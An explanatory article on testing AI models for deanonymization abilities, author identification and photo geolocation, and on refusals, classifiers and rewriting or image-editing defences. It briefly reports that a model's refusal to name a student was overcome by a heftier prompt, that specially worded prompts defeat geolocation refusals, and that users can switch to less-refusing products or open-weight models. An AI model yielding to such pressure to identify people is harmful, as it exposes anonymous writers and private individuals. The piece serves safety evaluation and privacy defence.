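One clear success is enough to show that a model has an ability, provided that luck and leaked information can't explain it. Failures are much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, partly because of chance. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, twenty attempts will all fail about 12% of the time. More attempts reduce that risk, but they don't help if the prompt is poor or the model lacks a tool that other users will have.

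In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-4.1 to list 20 people who might have written a news article. Although the agent could search the web, its list included the true author for only 1.2% of 1,000 articles. With a database of journalists' earlier articles, the figure rose to 78.1%. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the agent posed little threat to anonymous journalists.

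A refusal can also look like a lack of ability. Claude at first declined to identify the author of Piper's college application essay because that meant naming a student, and the test would have recorded a failure if Piper had stopped there. Claude answered correctly after what The Argument calls a "slightly heftier prompt."

A similar cause may explain why OpenAI considered GPT-4 poor at geolocation early on, a view that Ritter's team contradicted. A negative result therefore applies only to the prompts, tools and settings that the testers tried.

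### Searching automatically

People can only test for abilities they think of. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a language model think of the tests instead. One model, called the scientist, proposes tasks for another, called the subject, and the two can be copies of the same model. The process runs in a loop:

1. The scientist reads a random sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task, with instructions and computer code for scoring the answer.
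2. It tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty.
3. A filter finds the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist discards the proposal if it isn't interestingly different from them.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Code scores answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
5. The system records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a weakness if it fails consistently.

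With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 different tasks at a cost of about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. But when asked to reverse the words of a nine-word sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

The search was still finding new tasks when it ended, with about a fifth of new proposals passing the filter. The results also depended heavily on the choice of scientist, so a single scientist finds only part of what a model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 2,873 tasks for the same subject, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes.

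The weakest part of the automatic search is the judging. Human reviewers found 92% of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, but the automatic judge was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight is doubtful. The task describes a solid from the front and the side, but the two views imply different heights, and GPT-4o answered with a pyramid that is both 3 and 5 units high. An automatic search is most useful for finding abilities that nobody expected, but a judge is often least able to recognise a correct answer when testing those abilities.

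This system would probably have missed both geolocation and author identification. It used only text, so the scientist could not have shown the subject a photo. The scientist could have asked who wrote a passage, but it had no access to the internet or to files, so it would have had to supply the passage from memory. That would test whether the subject remembers a famous text, whereas Piper's test needed prose that no model had seen. A better search would give the scientist private or very recent material with known answers, such as dated photos or signed letters, and let it choose which hidden facts to ask about.

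*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) takes up the same idea. Its prompt calls for tasks that "could reveal surprising capabilities or failures" and that separate models with different levels of expertise. The prompt also lets the scientist record a prediction of whether the subject will succeed. These predictions could be valuable because the tasks on which they were wrong are a better guide to surprises than a list of everything the subject can do.

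### What developers test

Developers now test for some of these skills themselves. Besides the photo and Twitter tests, Anthropic's September 2026 study measured how well models can tell which accounts on different platforms belong to the same person. It used 200 collections of invented posts and messages, set among protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Mythos Preview did best. It took about 11 minutes to assess a typical collection of 37,000 words, which an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. A language model wrote the posts, which were sometimes repetitive, so Anthropic treats the results as a comparison between models more than as a measure of real-world performance.

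The study did not test whether a model could name a writer from a single text, although Piper had reported that ability five months earlier. Companies could cover the ability in the system cards they publish with new models, but the card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes only an anecdote about a related skill, in which a message in English received a reply in Russian. Desai and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, published the first large test of author naming in November.

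Companies also learn from what their users try to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, some involving surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such monitoring shows which abilities people already find useful, but only after someone has tried to misuse them and only on the company's own service.

### Refusals and classifiers

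The simplest way to limit a skill is to train the model to refuse. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but on fewer than 2% of texts when the researchers used an API. Fable also answered "anonymous" for 151 texts, mostly because it found too little evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

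Through Claude Code, the same model gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, or 26%, compared with 14 through the API. This may be because Claude Code adds its own instructions to each request. Fable's knowledge of the writers was the same in both cases, so the refusal rate depends on the product as much as the model, and people who want an answer can use the product that refuses less often.

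Refusals are no more reliable for photos. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) that specially worded prompts could overcome them completely. An attacker can also switch to a model that doesn't refuse, or run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without any company's safeguards.

A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. Anthropic says it has introduced classifiers against misuse for surveillance and weapons, but it describes only the weapons classifiers in detail and gives no figures on how much they catch. It expects them to be imperfect because the engineering used in weapons also has harmless uses. Geolocation is harder to screen, because a stalker and a grandchild with an old family album may upload similar pictures and ask the same question. A classifier would have to rely on other signs, such as many requests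 about one person.

### Rewriting a text

Writers can try to stay anonymous by having an AI model rewrite their prose. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each writer's style harder to recognise without changing the meaning. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% and Argon's from 10.0% to 6.9%. On the private reviews by six researchers, both models' accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. But Opus could still name an author for 31.4% of the research papers, down from 34.7%.

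The differences offer some evidence of how much these models rely on style. Rewriting removed almost two thirds of the correct answers for private reviews but only a tenth for papers, whose subject matter and references stay the same when the wording changes. The comparison is rough, because Argon may have left some of the style intact or dropped some of the content. Rewriting gave well-known writers little protection. Of the 34 stories by the writers most familiar to it, Opus attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards.

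Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tried a more targeted method in *I Am No One*. A small language model reads five samples of a person's writing, describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, and then rewrites new texts to suppress those habits. On blog posts by ten authors, the score of a program trained to tell the authors apart fell from 66 to 26 out of 100. On online reviews by nine people, it fell from 77 to 21, but rose to 35 when the researchers retrained the program on rewritten reviews.

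The description of a person's habits contributed less than these figures suggest, because asking for a neutral style without any description lowered the scores to 24 and 23. The rewriting also lost some meaning. For example, one blogger's "interesting article on human stupidity" became an intriguing piece about human behaviour patterns. The program had only nine or ten people to choose from and far less knowledge than Fable, so the results don't show that this method would hide a writer from a leading model.

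### Editing a photo

Photos may be easier to protect, because the most revealing clue is often small. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small sign in Khmer script on a floor, which places an otherwise ordinary scene in Cambodia. The system lists such clues, removes or alters them, and adds faint noise to disguise what remains. It then guesses the location again and repeats the process until the guess is wrong or it reaches its limit on attempts. It rejects any edit that changes the main objects in the picture.

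The share of photos that attackers could place in the right city fell from 41.2% to 9.9% across 11 combinations of models and methods. Two earlier methods that only add noise reduced it to 24.5% and 19.7%. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its edits also worked against the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 13.8%. Protecting a photo typically cost $0.32 and took about eight minutes.

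The user has to give the system the true location so that it can stop at the right point. Unless the user runs an open model privately, an AI company receives both the photo and its location. Wu and colleagues also excluded pictures dominated by a famous landmark, reasoning that people who post them usually want to show where they are.

Wang and colleagues alter the whole image in ways that are hard to see, instead of removing objects. On one set of personal photos, the share that GPT-5 placed within 1 km of where they were taken fell from 19% to 2%, but the share within 200 km fell only from 89% to 74%. This could keep a stranger from finding someone's street, but usually not from learning which part of the country they live in.

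Neither method can protect a photo that is already online in its original form. An edited photo may also stay online for years, and later models may be able to use clues that current models cannot use.

### Why not remove the knowledge?

A developer could try to remove the skill from the model instead of blocking its use, but it is too late to do this for existing models. Deleting old posts does not change the weights a model learned from them, and nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model.

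For future models, developers could remove usernames and bylines from the training data, or replace them with random codes. The model might still learn a person's style, but it would have less opportunity to connect the style with a name. Removing forum usernames would probably reduce the model's usefulness only a little, because few ordinary requests depend on who wrote a particular comment. Removing authors' names would reduce it much more, because the model could not then attribute a quotation, discuss a novelist's style or suggest which researchers to consult about a problem.

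Geolocation is even harder to limit, because it depends on vision and knowledge of the world that almost every user wants. To recognise the pub in Cape Town, Mythos 5 needed to read a sign and know that the pub existed, and it would need the same abilities to recommend a pub to a tourist.

Removing one person's writing from a model's training data would do least to hide where that person lives, because the model learns from other people's writing which places are associated with clues such as hook turns.
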